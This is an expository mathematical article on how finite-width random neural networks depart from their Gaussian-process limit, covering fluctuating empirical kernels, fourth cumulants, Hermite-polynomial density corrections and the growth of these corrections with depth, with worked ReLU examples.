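# Finite-width corrections to the Gaussian limit of neural networks, and the symmetries they break

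## Random networks as distributions over functions, and their Gaussian limit

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through layers of simple units, called neurons, to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. The initial weights are usually drawn at random. An untrained network is therefore a random function, and the architecture and the distribution of the weights together define a probability distribution over functions, called the function distribution.

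The width n of a network is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, meaning each layer between input and output. As n grows at fixed depth, the distribution over functions approaches a Gaussian process, which is well understood and allows exact calculations. Networks used in practice have finite width, and their distributions differ from this limit by corrections of order 1/n. These corrections can break symmetries, since the Gaussian limit may stay the same when all inputs are rotated or shifted even if the finite-width distribution does not.

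Random networks matter because training starts from one, and the weights of a very wide network move so little during training that the starting distribution shapes much of the outcome. In Bayesian statistics, the distribution over functions also serves as the prior, which describes what one believes about the unknown function before seeing data.

### One hidden layer

The smallest interesting network has one hidden layer and one output:

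f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_j φ(w_j·x), with the sum over neurons j = 1, …, n.

Neuron j forms a weighted sum w_j·x of the input's coordinates, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ (the activation function) and multiplies the result by an output weight a_j. All the weights are independent with mean zero. The a_j have variance 1 and the d entries of each w_j have variance 1/d, so w_j·x has variance |x|²/d. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, max(0, z). The version used here is the normalised ReLU, √2 max(0, z), and the reason for the factor √2 is given with the recursion below.

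With a single input coordinate (d = 1), the whole distribution over functions is easy to describe. A ReLU neuron with positive w_j responds only to positive x, and one with negative w_j only to negative x. Their sum f therefore consists of two straight rays that meet at the origin, with f(x) = s₊x on the right and f(x) = s₋|x| on the left. The slope s₊ is (1/√n) Σ √2 a_j w_j over the neurons with positive w_j, and s₋ is the same sum with |w_j| over the others, so drawing the 2n weights amounts to drawing two slopes. The functions are harder to list when d = 1000, but drawing weights still means drawing a function. No single draw is privileged, as Halverson (2026) points out in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, which is why theorists study the distribution and its averages.

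### Gaussian processes, kernels and cumulants

A *Gaussian process* is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For example, the line G(x) = sx with a standard normal slope s is a Gaussian process, because its values at any finite set of inputs are all fixed multiples of s.

The *kernel* is the covariance of the function's values at two inputs. For a function with mean zero, it is K(x, x′) = E[f(x) f(x′)], where E denotes the average over draws. For the random line, K(x, x′) = xx′. The kernel alone determines a Gaussian process of mean zero. Conversely, every symmetric function of two inputs is the kernel of such a process, provided it never gives a weighted sum of the process's values a negative variance, as Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) recall in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*.

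*Cumulants* are combinations of moments that vanish above second order for a Gaussian, so the higher ones measure departure from it. The first two are the mean and the variance. For a variable X of mean zero the fourth is E[X⁴] − 3E[X²]²; a fair coin that pays +1 or −1 has fourth cumulant 1 − 3 = −2. For four variables of mean zero there is a joint version,

E[X₁X₂X₃X₄] − E[X₁X₂]E[X₃X₄] − E[X₁X₃]E[X₂X₄] − E[X₁X₄]E[X₂X₃],

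which subtracts everything that the covariances already account for.

*Excess kurtosis* is the fourth cumulant of a variable divided by its squared variance, so it doesn't depend on the variable's units. The product of two independent standard normal variables has variance 1 and fourth moment 9, so its excess kurtosis is 6, and it takes extreme values far more often than a Gaussian does. The output of a one-neuron network with φ(z) = z and Gaussian weights is such a product when the input satisfies |x|² = d.

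Most of the argument that follows relies on two rules about cumulants. The cumulants of a sum of independent variables are the sums of their cumulants, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its k-th cumulant by c^k.

### The central limit theorem in function space

The Gaussian limit for one hidden layer is the central limit theorem, applied at several inputs simultaneously. Choose any m inputs x₁, …, x_m and collect what neuron j contributes at each of them into one vector:

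v_j = a_j (φ(w_j·x₁), …, φ(w_j·x_m)).

Neuron j has its own a_j and its own w_j, so the n vectors v_1, …, v_n are independent and share one distribution. Their mean is zero, because a_j has mean zero and is independent of w_j. The entries of a single v_j do depend on each other, since the same w_j meets every input. Their covariance is

K(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)],

the average being over one random weight vector w. The network's outputs at the m inputs are the vector (1/√n) Σ v_j. Its covariance is (1/n) · n · K = K, whatever n may be. For one hidden layer, then, the kernel of a finite network is already the kernel of the limit; Halverson stresses that this formula is exact at every width.

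By the central limit theorem, the sum of n independent, identically distributed random vectors with finite variance, divided by √n, approaches a Gaussian vector as n grows, with the same covariance as each summand. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) write out this step for two inputs in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, and the same argument works for any finite number of inputs.

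The cumulant rules show what happens to everything else in the distribution. The n independent terms contribute a factor n to the k-th cumulant and the prefactor 1/√n contributes n^(−k/2), so the k-th cumulant of the output is n^(1−k/2) times that of a single neuron's contribution. At k = 2 the two factors cancel and the covariance stays put. At k = 4 the cumulant falls like 1/n, and higher ones fall faster. (This version of the argument needs the higher moments to exist. The theorem itself needs only the variance.)

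The limiting Gaussians for different finite sets of inputs agree wherever the sets overlap, so by Kolmogorov's extension theorem there is a single random function whose values on each finite set follow the corresponding Gaussian. This function is the Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel K. In the example with two rays, K(x, x′) equals xx′ when the inputs have the same sign and 0 when they have opposite signs, and s₊ and s₋ become independent standard normal variables in the limit.

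### Deeper networks and the kernel recursion

A deep network repeats the construction. Write z_i⁰(x) = w_i·x for the first weighted sums and, for each later layer ℓ,

z_i^ℓ(x) = (1/√n) Σ W_ij^ℓ φ(z_j^(ℓ−1)(x)), with the sum over j = 1, …, n,

where the weights W_ij^ℓ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. A network with L hidden layers has output z^L, and L = 1 gives back f above.

The central limit theorem no longer applies directly. Two neurons in the second hidden layer have separate incoming weights, but they both read the same first layer, so their values are dependent and the output is not a sum of independent terms. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, deals with this by conditioning. Suppose the weights are Gaussian, and hold the last hidden layer fixed. The output is then a sum of fresh Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients,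 which makes it exactly Gaussian, with covariance

(1/n) Σ φ(z_j(x)) φ(z_j(x′)), with the sum over j = 1, …, n.

This average over one network's neurons is the empirical kernel, which varies from draw to draw. Hanin proved that the neurons depend on each other so weakly that a law of large numbers still holds, and the empirical kernel therefore converges to a constant as n grows. With a constant covariance, the output is Gaussian in the limit. He then replaced the Gaussian weights with general ones, one weight at a time, and showed that the total change in the output's distribution disappears as n grows.

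The constant obeys a recursion from layer to layer:

K⁰(x, x′) = x·x′/d, and K^ℓ(x, x′) = E[φ(u) φ(u′)],

where (u, u′) is a Gaussian pair of mean zero with variances K^(ℓ−1)(x, x) and K^(ℓ−1)(x′, x′) and covariance K^(ℓ−1)(x, x′). Three numbers enter at each layer for a given pair of inputs and a two-dimensional Gaussian average gives the next covariance, so a computer can run the recursion through any number of layers without drawing a single weight.

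For the normalised ReLU at one input the average takes a line. Let q = K^(ℓ−1)(x, x), the variance of u. Half of E[u²] = q comes from positive values of u, by symmetry, and the ReLU keeps only that half. Hence

K^ℓ(x, x) = E[2 max(0, u)²] = 2 · q/2 = q.

The factor √2 keeps the variance at |x|²/d at every depth. Without it, the variance would halve at each layer, leaving about a thousandth after ten layers. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, use the same normalisation for general activation functions, requiring E[φ(G)²] = 1 for a standard normal G.

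Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, reproduce a closed form for how the correlation between two inputs changes across a ReLU layer. If K(x, x) = K(x′, x′) = 1 and the correlation is cos θ at one layer, it is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π at the next. Two inputs at right angles start with correlation 0. Their correlation is 1/π, about 0.32, after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. It approaches 1 with depth, so a very deep ReLU network in the Gaussian limit hardly distinguishes inputs of equal length.

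### The theorems and what they assume

Radford Neal found the Gaussian limit for networks with one hidden layer in his doctoral work in the 1990s. He wanted priors over weights that would still make sense as the number of neurons went to infinity, and he also studied weights with infinite variance, for which the limit need not be Gaussian. Williams built on this result in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, deriving explicit kernels for particular activation functions. Little further work followed for two decades, and Halverson guesses that researchers were busy with other methods.

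Two groups extended the result to deep networks at the same 2018 conference. Lee and colleagues sent the widths to infinity one layer after another, so that each layer receives inputs that are already Gaussian. This makes the induction easy, but in a real network all the layers have finite width at once, and Matthews and colleagues pointed out that how fast one layer approaches its limit might affect the distribution in the next. They proved convergence with all the widths growing simultaneously, even at different rates. Hanin's 2021 proof makes the weakest assumptions about the weights.

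These theorems assume that depth stays fixed while n grows, and that the weights are independent with variance proportional to 1/n once the prefactor is absorbed into them. If the number of layers grows in proportion to n, the Gaussian limit fails. For one hidden layer with a scalar output, it is enough that each neuron's contribution has finite variance. The deep theorems need stronger assumptions. Matthews and colleagues assume Gaussian weights and an activation function that satisfies |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u|, which admits the ReLU and excludes the exponential. Hanin allows any weight distribution with all moments finite and activation functions that grow at most polynomially.

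The basic Gaussian limit theorem covers the network's values at a finite set of inputs, which does not by itself imply that the random functions converge as functions. Matthews and colleagues extend it to countable sets of inputs, but their result leaves out properties such as continuity. Hanin proves convergence of the whole function on any closed and bounded region.

His paper also gives two caveats. Many networks add a random constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum. If the output's bias has a fixed non-Gaussian distribution, the limit is not Gaussian either, because there is only one such bias and so no averaging over it. The distribution of the first layer's weights also still affects the kernel at infinite width, because the input dimension d stays fixed and the central limit theorem does not apply in that layer.

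Other architectures have the same kind of limit, with n replaced by the number of channels in a convolutional network or the number of attention heads in a transformer. The experiments in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) include recurrent networks, which reuse one weight matrix at every time step, and residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. Both approached their predicted limits as the width grew.

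### What the limit is good for

With a Gaussian process as prior, Bayesian prediction requires only linear algebra, and no network is trained. Given training inputs with kernel matrix K, targets t and noise of variance σ², the predicted mean at a new input is k·(K + σ²I)⁻¹t, where k is the vector of kernel values between the new input and the training inputs. Using 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Lee and colleagues' best ReLU Gaussian process classified 55.7% of the test images correctly, against 53.1% for their best trained fully connected ReLU network. Both accuracies are low for image classification because neither method uses the layout of the pixels, but the comparison between them is fair.

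Matthews and colleagues compared the limit with fully Bayesian finite networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The predictions agreed closely on five of six small datasets. For one of these five, with 100 data points, the network calculation took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds. On the sixth, which covers the water resistance of yacht hulls, the finite network made clearly better predictions than its limit. One dataset is weak evidence that finite width helps, but it shows that a network with 50 neurons per layer can behave differently from its infinite-width limit on real data.

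### The prefactor decides the limit

The Gaussian limit arises under standard scaling, where the prefactor is 1/√n. Mean-field scaling uses 1/n instead, which makes the sum over neurons a plain average. The variance of f(x) at a random start is then K(x, x)/n, so the initial function vanishes as n grows. During training, however, the hidden layer can adapt to the data even at infinite width. Halverson derives the boundary between the two behaviors by multiplying the standard network by an extra factor n^(−c) and finding when the hidden neurons' values change, in finite training time, by an amount that stays fixed as n grows. This happens at c = 1/2, which for one hidden layer turns 1/√n into 1/n. For smaller c, including the standard c = 0, the change goes to zero as n grows.

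### What the kernel leaves out

In standard scaling, the mean and kernel fully determine the distribution of an infinitely wide network. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) builds its account of finite width on this fact. With one hidden layer, the mean is zero and the kernel is the same at every width n, so a network with a single neuron has the same mean and kernel as the limit, but a different distribution. In the example with two rays, a single neuron responds on only one side of the origin, so one of the slopes s₊ and s₋ is always zero. The slopes are uncorrelated at every width, so their covariance does not capture this dependence. With a hundred neurons, the dependence is much weaker but still present.

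## Why a finite network is not Gaussian: the fluctuating kernel

We can draw a network's hidden weights first and then its output weights. As in Hanin's proof of the Gaussian limit, if the output weights are Gaussian, then for fixed hidden weights the output is exactly Gaussian at any width, with the empirical kernel K̂(x, x′) as its covariance. At finite n, K̂ varies with the hidden weights, and this randomness is the only reason the output is not Gaussian.

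### A Gaussian with a random variance

At a single input only one entry of the empirical kernel matters, V = K̂(x, x), and the output is

f = √V · G,

where G is a standard normal variable independent of V. The distribution of f is a mixture of Gaussians, an average of bell curves with different variances. Hidden layers with a large V contribute extreme outputs and those with a small V contribute outputs close to zero. Compared with a single Gaussian of the same overall variance, the mixture has more probability near zero and far from it, and less in between.

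The fourth cumulant follows in one line. Since E[G²] = 1 and E[G⁴] = 3, the output has E[f²] = E[V] and E[f⁴] = 3E[V²], so

E[f⁴] − 3E[f²]² = 3(E[V²] − E[V]²) = 3 Var(V).

The variance of V is never negative, so the output of a network with Gaussian output weights never has negative excess kurtosis. The excess kurtosis is zero only if V is the same for every draw of the hidden weights.

A finite network's output can be exactly Gaussian at each input even though the function is not a Gaussian process. Take φ(z) = sign(z). Then φ² = 1, so V = 1 in every draw, and the output at any one input is Gaussian even with a single neuron. But for two orthogonal inputs, K̂(x, x′) is the average of n independent fair ±1 variables and has variance 1/n. The sum f(x) + f(x′) then has variance 2 + 2K̂(x, x′), which is random, so the sum is not Gaussian. A full account has to follow every entry of the kernel,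 including those that link different inputs.

Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, proves results for all "conditionally Gaussian" vectors, which are random vectors that are Gaussian once some other variables are known. Such vectors appear well beyond neural networks, but networks are the main application. The argument also holds for deep networks, because one can fix the last hidden layer in the same way, but depth makes the kernel harder to determine. *Convergence of neural networks to Gaussian mixture distribution* (2022) proves that if only the last hidden layer grows to infinite width, the output of a deep network tends to a mixture of Gaussians. Averaging over infinitely many neurons in the last layer removes the randomness of that layer, but the average still depends on the random weights of the finite layers before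 it. The output of a network with ten neurons in its first hidden layer and a million in its second is therefore far from Gaussian.

### The fourth cumulant as covariances of the kernel

The same two-stage calculation works for any four outputs f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄. They may be one function's values at four inputs, or values of different output neurons. Write K̂₁₂ for the covariance of f₁ and f₂ once the hidden layer is fixed. For jointly Gaussian variables of mean zero, the expected product of four is a sum over the three ways of splitting them into two pairs, a rule known as Isserlis' theorem or, in physics, Wick's theorem. With the hidden layer fixed,

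E[f₁f₂f₃f₄ | hidden layer] = K̂₁₂K̂₃₄ + K̂₁₃K̂₂₄ + K̂₁₄K̂₂₃.

Now average over hidden layers. The joint fourth cumulant subtracts E[f₁f₂]E[f₃f₄], which is E[K̂₁₂]E[K̂₃₄], and the two similar products. Each expected product of kernel entries loses the product of its expectations, which leaves

κ(f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄) = Cov(K̂₁₂, K̂₃₄) + Cov(K̂₁₃, K̂₂₄) + Cov(K̂₁₄, K̂₂₃).

If all four outputs are the same, each term is Var(V) and the sum is 3 Var(V), as before. Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, found this three-pairing structure at leading order in 1/n, using methods from particle physics. Nica and Ortmann show that the formula is exact at every width and depth, and extend it to all higher cumulants. The sixth cumulant, for example, is a sum over the 15 ways of splitting six outputs into three pairs, and each pairing contributes a joint third cumulant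 of three kernel entries. They give two proofs of the general formula, and the language model Claude discovered the shorter one.

With one hidden layer, K̂ is an average over n independent neurons, so each covariance on the right is exactly 1/n times the corresponding covariance for one neuron. Consistent with this, the fourth cumulant and excess kurtosis measured in the simulations in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* both fall as 1/n.

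The formula also shows how strongly the slopes s₊ = f(1) and s₋ = f(−1) of the one-dimensional ReLU network depend on each other. No neuron responds at both inputs, so K̂(1, −1) is zero in every draw, and two of the three pairings vanish. The third is the covariance of K̂(1, 1) with K̂(−1, −1). Each neuron adds to only one of these numbers, so their covariance is −1/n, and a network with an unusually steep ray on the right tends to have a flatter one on the left. The joint cumulant is also −1/n, which is only −0.01 at n = 100.

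### Why the odd cumulants vanish

The first correction to a central limit theorem usually comes from the third cumulant, which measures skewness and falls only as 1/√n. In a wide network it would dominate the fourth cumulant, but it is zero here if the distribution of the a_j is symmetric about zero. Flipping the sign of every a_j then changes no probability but turns f into −f, so f and −f are equally likely. Every expected product of an odd number of outputs therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero, and the odd cumulants are zero too.

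The argument requires the output weights to have a symmetric distribution, but not a Gaussian one, and it requires no symmetry in the hidden weights or the activation function. Output weights with mean zero but a skewed distribution generally leave a third cumulant of order 1/√n. Common initialisation schemes use uniform or Gaussian distributions centred on zero, which are symmetric, so in practice the leading correction is the fourth cumulant.

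### The ReLU, worked through

For the normalised ReLU the numbers come out by hand. Choose an input with |x|² = d, so that each weighted sum w_j·x is a standard normal variable G. The factor √2 already ensures that E[φ(G)²] = 1. Half of E[G⁴] = 3 likewise comes from positive G, hence

E[φ(G)⁴] = 4 · 3/2 = 6.

The variance of φ(G)² is 6 − 1 = 5. Since V is the average of n independent copies of φ(G)²,

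Var(V) = 5/n and excess kurtosis = 3 · 5/n = 15/n.

The excess kurtosis is 15/n, or 0.15 at n = 100. *A Gaussian integral formula for the Hermite polynomials* (Nica and Ortmann, 2025) derives the same 15 without the empirical kernel. One neuron contributes the product of an output weight and φ(G), whose fourth moment is 3 · 6 = 18, and subtracting 3 leaves a fourth cumulant of 15. The factor 1/n then follows from the cumulant rules.

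About half the ReLU neurons are inactive at any given input, and the number of active ones varies from draw to draw. This variation accounts for 1 of the 5. The other 4 come from variation in how strongly the active neurons respond.

The constant depends on the activation function. The table compares four activation functions, each scaled so that E[φ²] = 1, at one input with |x|² = d and with Gaussian output weights.

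| Activation function | E[φ⁴] | Var(V) | Excess kurtosis | At n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(z) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| √2 cos(z + b), b a random phase | 1.5 | 0.5/n | 1.5/n | 0.015 |
| z | 3 | 2/n | 6/n | 0.06 |
| √2 max(0, z) | 6 | 5/n | 15/n | 0.15 |

*Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (2023) uses the cosine network as its example and derives a fourth cumulant proportional to 1/n. V fluctuates little in this network because the activations are bounded and the random phases are uniform. By this measure, a cosine network with 10 neurons is as close to Gaussian as a ReLU network with 100.

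At n = 100 the excess kurtosis is only 0.15, but the standard deviation of V is √0.05, about 0.22, so one hidden layer can easily give its outputs a variance of 0.8 and another a variance of 1.2. This standard deviation falls only as 1/√n and is still 0.07 at n = 1,000. The excess kurtosis is much smaller because, in the average over hidden layers, the bell curves that are too broad largely cancel those that are too narrow, leaving only a second-order remainder of size 1/n.

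### Two outputs of one network

Many networks have several outputs, for instance one score for each class of image. Each output has its own weights but all of them use the same hidden layer. At one input, two outputs are

f₁ = √V · G₁ and f₂ = √V · G₂,

with G₁ and G₂ independent standard normal variables and a single V that multiplies both. Their covariance is E[V]E[G₁]E[G₂] = 0 at every width. They are still dependent, since a hidden layer with a large V makes both outputs likely to be large in size. In the cumulant formula the empirical kernel between different outputs is zero, so of the three pairings only the one that matches f₁ with f₁ and f₂ with f₂ contributes:

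κ(f₁, f₁, f₂, f₂) = Var(V) = 5/n for the normalised ReLU.

This is also the covariance of f₁² and f₂², whose correlation is 5/(2n + 15), or 0.29 for a single neuron and 0.023 for a hundred. The outputs depend on each other only through their magnitudes, so the sign of one does not help predict the sign of the other.

Nica and Ortmann turn the cumulant into a statement about probabilities. To leading order, the joint density of the two outputs at the values y₁ and y₂ is the product of their separate densities times

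1 + (κ/4)(y₁² − 1)(y₂² − 1), with κ = κ(f₁, f₁, f₂, f₂).

The factor is above 1 when both outputs are more than one standard deviation from zero or both are less, and below 1 when one is more and the other less. For a ReLU network with n = 100, two outputs of size 2 occur together about 11% more often than they would if they were independent. If one output equals 3, the expected square of the other rises from 1 to about 1.2. Nica and Ortmann also sampled about two million pairs of neurons from ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and found that the neurons in a pair were uncorrelated but not independent.

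In the limit V is constant, the factor is 1 everywhere, and the outputs become independent Gaussian processes. *Deep neural networks with dependent weights* (2022) calls this independence "generally undesirable". Under an infinitely wide prior, data about one output do not change predictions for another, even if the two quantities are closely related, although a shared hidden layer is supposed to let outputs use what they have in common. The paper also quotes Radford Neal's remark that in the Gaussian limit each hidden neuron's contribution is negligible, so no neuron represents a feature of the data. To fix this, it proposes giving all weights that leave one neuron a common random scale. The limit is then a mixture of Gaussian processes, and randomness like that of V in a finite network can survive at infinite width. Finite width alone restores only a weak dependence (a correlation of 0.023).

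### The corrected density

The random-variance picture also gives the shape of the output's density. For a fixed hidden layer the density is a Gaussian p_V(y) with variance V, and the density of f is the average of p_V(y) over V. If V stays close to its mean of 1, one can expand p_V in powers of V − 1. A Gaussian density obeys the equation for the spread of heat, by which differentiating once with respect to the variance is the same as taking half the second derivative with respect to y. The expansion is therefore

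p_V = p + (V − 1) · (1/2) p″ + (1/2)(V − 1)² · (1/4) p⁗ + …,

where p is the standard normal density and the primes count derivatives with respect to y. Averaging over V removes the second term, since V − 1 has mean zero, and turns the third into (Var(V)/8) p⁗. The fourth derivative of p is p times a polynomial, the fourth Hermite polynomial

He₄(y) = y⁴ − 6y² + 3.

Since Var(V) is a third of the fourth cumulant κ₄, the result is

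density of f at y ≈ p(y) · [1 + (κ₄/24) He₄(y)].

For the normalised ReLU with one hidden layer, κ₄/24 = 15/(24n) = 5/(8n). Nica and Ortmann call distributions of this form para-Gaussian. Their proof covers networks of any depth with several inputs and outputs, and it follows the same expansion with a random matrix in place of V. The formula is the first term of the Edgeworth expansion, a classical refinement of the central limit theorem.

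The coefficients of He₄ ensure that the correction changes only the fourth cumulant. The integral of p He₄ is zero, as are the integrals of p He₄ times y, y² and y³, so the corrected density still integrates to 1 and has mean 0, variance 1 and no skewness. The integral of p He₄ y⁴ is 24, so the coefficient κ₄/24 raises the fourth moment from 3 to exactly 3 + κ₄.

He₄ is positive for |y| below 0.74, negative from there to 2.33 and positive beyond, as expected for a mixture of broad and narrow bell curves. With a ReLU and n = 100, the density is 1.9% higher than the Gaussian at y = 0 and 3.8% lower at y = 1.73, where the relative shortfall is largest. The correction moves about 0.9% of the probability. The relative change is much larger in the tails. The density at y = 4 is about double the Gaussian value, and the probability of an output beyond three standard deviations rises from 0.27% to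 about 0.37%. The Gaussian limit is therefore safe to use for the typical output of a random network with 100 neurons, but not for the frequency of rare outputs.

The bracket is negative for some y if κ₄ exceeds 4, which for the ReLU means n of 3 or less, so the formula is not a valid density in that case. Very far out, the true density falls off roughly as exp(−y√(n/2)), more slowly than any polynomial times a Gaussian. All n ReLU neurons are inactive with probability 2^(−n), and the output is then exactly 0, so strictly speaking f has no density at 0. At n = 100 that probability is below 10^(−30).

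*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) avoids the approximation by giving the exact density of the output at finite width in terms of Meijer G-functions, a broad family of special functions. It finds that the output becomes more Gaussian with width and heavier-tailed with depth. The Hermite form is less exact, but it shows the size and shape of the correction directly, and it extends to several inputs.

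Adding further terms does not always improve the approximation. Celli computes the next one for the ReLU network, (11/(12n²)) He₆(y), where He₆ is the sixth Hermite polynomial. In comparisons with simulated networks, the corrections up to this term are mostly more accurate than the plain Gaussian at small widths. A version that also includes the eighth polynomial does badly at those widths because high-order Hermite polynomials oscillate strongly. It becomes the best approximation only at very large widths.

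### The first simulations

Antognini (2019), in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, was the first to test the Hermite form for networks with one hidden layer. The derivation groups the neurons in pairs, adds the two contributions in each pair and divides by √2 to keep the variance fixed, without using a random variance. This operation leaves a Gaussian unchanged and multiplies a small deviation shaped like the k-th Hermite polynomial by 2^(1−k/2), so a fourth-order deviation halves each time. Reducing n neurons to one sum takes log₂ n rounds of pairing, which leaves 1/n of the original fourth-order deviation.

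Antognini tested the predicted deviation from a Gaussian by recording the outputs of 10⁸ random networks, each with 128 ReLU neurons, at the input x = 1. The test compared cumulative distributions because, unlike densities, they can be estimated without choosing bins. The predicted difference between the cumulative distribution of the outputs and that of a Gaussian with the same variance is a multiple of y³ − 3y times the Gaussian density, where y is the output in standard deviations. The simulated difference followed this curve closely.

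A second set of simulations varied the width from 8 to 148 neurons, with 10⁷ networks at each width. The fitted size of the deviation fell as n^(−1.07), close to the predicted n^(−1). It fell slightly faster at the smallest widths, probably because terms beyond the fourth, which shrink faster, still matter there.

These networks had uniformly distributed weights, then the default in common software, so their outputs are not exactly Gaussian given the hidden layer. The neurons' contributions are still independent and symmetric, so the leading correction is still the fourth Hermite polynomial. Its coefficient is smaller, because the excess kurtosis is 3.48/n for uniform weights in both layers, less than a quarter of the 15/n for Gaussian weights. The simulations therefore confirm the shape of the correction and its rate of decay, but not the constant 15. Nica and Ortmann tested Gaussian weights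 at n = 100 with two, four and eight hidden layers, using about 17 million draws per setting. The Hermite-corrected density matched the samples better than the plain Gaussian did.

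## How the correction grows with depth, and how fast it vanishes with width

With one hidden layer, a ReLU network's output at one input has an excess kurtosis of 15/n, because V, the output's variance for fixed hidden weights, is an average over n neurons and so still fluctuates. In a deeper network, the second hidden layer averages over n neurons whose variance is itself random. The fluctuations therefore build up from layer to layer, and a width large enough to make a shallow network nearly Gaussian may be far too small for a deep one.

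### One input, exactly

Take an input with |x|² = d, and let V_ℓ be the variance of the weighted sums z^ℓ for fixed earlier layers. Before any hidden layer V_0 = 1, and V_ℓ is the random output variance of a network with ℓ hidden layers. Given the earlier layers, the neurons of a layer are independent, and neuron j has the value √V_ℓ · G_j with G_j standard normal. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so V_ℓ comes out of the sum:

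V_(ℓ+1) = (1/n) Σ φ(√V_ℓ · G_j)² = V_ℓ · (1/n) Σ φ(G_j)².

The last factor is independent of the earlier layers and has mean 1 and variance 5/n. Each hidden layer therefore keeps the mean of V at 1 and multiplies the mean of V² by 1 + 5/n. After ℓ hidden layers, Var(V_ℓ) = (1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1 and

excess kurtosis = 3[(1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1].

For a linear network, with φ(z) = z, the same argument gives an excess kurtosis of 3[(1 + 2/n)^ℓ − 1], because the variance of G² is 2. Nica and Ortmann include both formulas and trace them to Hanin and Nica's 2020 work on products of random matrices. The table shows the excess kurtosis at n = 100, next to the first-order estimate 15ℓ/n for the ReLU.

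| Hidden layers ℓ | ReLU, exact | ReLU, estimate 15ℓ/n | Linear, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 3.55 | 2.40 | 1.12 |
| 32 | 11.3 | 4.80 | 2.65 |

The effects of the layers multiply, so later layers add more to the variance of V than earlier ones. The estimate adds the same amount, 5/n, for every layer, so it is too low by 2% at two layers and 16% at eight, and it is less than half the true value at 32. The Hermite-corrected density fails at similar depths. At n = 100, it becomes negative for some outputs from 18 ReLU layers on.

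### The recursion for other activation functions

For most activation functions V does not factor out in this way, but a recursion still gives the leading correction. Yaida first derived this recursion for a single neuron's fourth cumulant. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin developed it much further in the monograph *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), with the methods and rigour usual in physics. In *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022), Hanin gave rigorous estimates for the cumulants. He showed that, to leading order in 1/n, the k-th cumulants in one layer depend only on cumulants of order k or lower in the previous layer. One can therefore solve for the kernel first, then the fourth cumulant, then higher cumulants.

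The case of one input shows how the recursion works. Let g be the function that takes the kernel at that input from one layer to the next, so that K_(ℓ+1) = g(K_ℓ). In a finite network V_ℓ differs from K_ℓ by a small random amount δ. The next layer responds in two ways. Its average over neurons is centred on g(K_ℓ + δ), which is close to g(K_ℓ) + g′(K_ℓ)δ, and it also has sampling noise of its own, because it again contains only n neurons. The two contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add. With C_ℓ = n Var(V_ℓ), this gives

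C_(ℓ+1) = Var(φ(u)²) + g′(K_ℓ)² C_ℓ,

up to terms of order 1/n, where u is a Gaussian variable with variance K_ℓ. The first term is the fresh fluctuation and the second is the old one, passed on with the factor g′². The excess kurtosis is 3C_ℓ/(nK_ℓ²). For the normalised ReLU g(K) = K, so the slope g′ is 1 and each layer adds 5, which reproduces the estimate 15ℓ/n.

When the slope is below 1, fluctuations at a single input stop accumulating with depth. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) studies tanh networks with random biases, in which the variance of the weighted sums settles at a steady value. When that value is 0.4 and the weights are tuned so that small differences between inputs neither grow nor shrink at infinite width, the slope is about 0.6. Each layer then passes on only 36% of the fluctuation variance from earlier layers, and the total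 levels off at about 1.6 times what a single layer adds. At one input, such a network stays within order 1/n of a Gaussian at any depth. The distance between two inputs has no steady value to return to in this setting, so its fluctuations keep accumulating.

For several inputs, the recursion has to follow the covariance of every pair of kernel entries. Let C^ℓ(12; 34) be n times the covariance of K̂₁₂ and K̂₃₄ after ℓ hidden layers. Nica and Ortmann prove a recursion for any finite set of inputs, which one can write as

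C^(ℓ+1)(12; 34) = S(12; 34) + Σ J(12; ij) J(34; kl) C^ℓ(ij; kl),

where the sum runs over all inputs i, j, k and l in the set. S(12; 34) is the fresh fluctuation, the covariance of φ(u₁)φ(u₂) and φ(u₃)φ(u₄) for Gaussian u. J(12; ij) measures how strongly the kernel entry for inputs 1 and 2 in the next layer responds to the entry for inputs i and j in this one. It is half the Gaussian average of the second derivative of φ(u₁)φ(u₂) with respect to u_i and u_j. The recursion is thus the ordinary rule for propagating errors, applied to a matrix, and a computer can run it without drawing any networks. The covariances give the fourth cumulant through the sum over three pairings.

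Beyond the first hidden layer, the average of the empirical kernel can also differ from the limiting kernel. Each entry of the next kernel is usually a curved function of the current entries, which fluctuate, and the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. For two inputs at right angles with |x|² = d, expanding the ReLU's kernel map to second order gives an output covariance after two hidden layers of about 0.494 − 0.29/n, or 0.491 at n = 100. The shift is zero in linear networks, where the kernel map is linear, and for the ReLU when the two inputs coincide.

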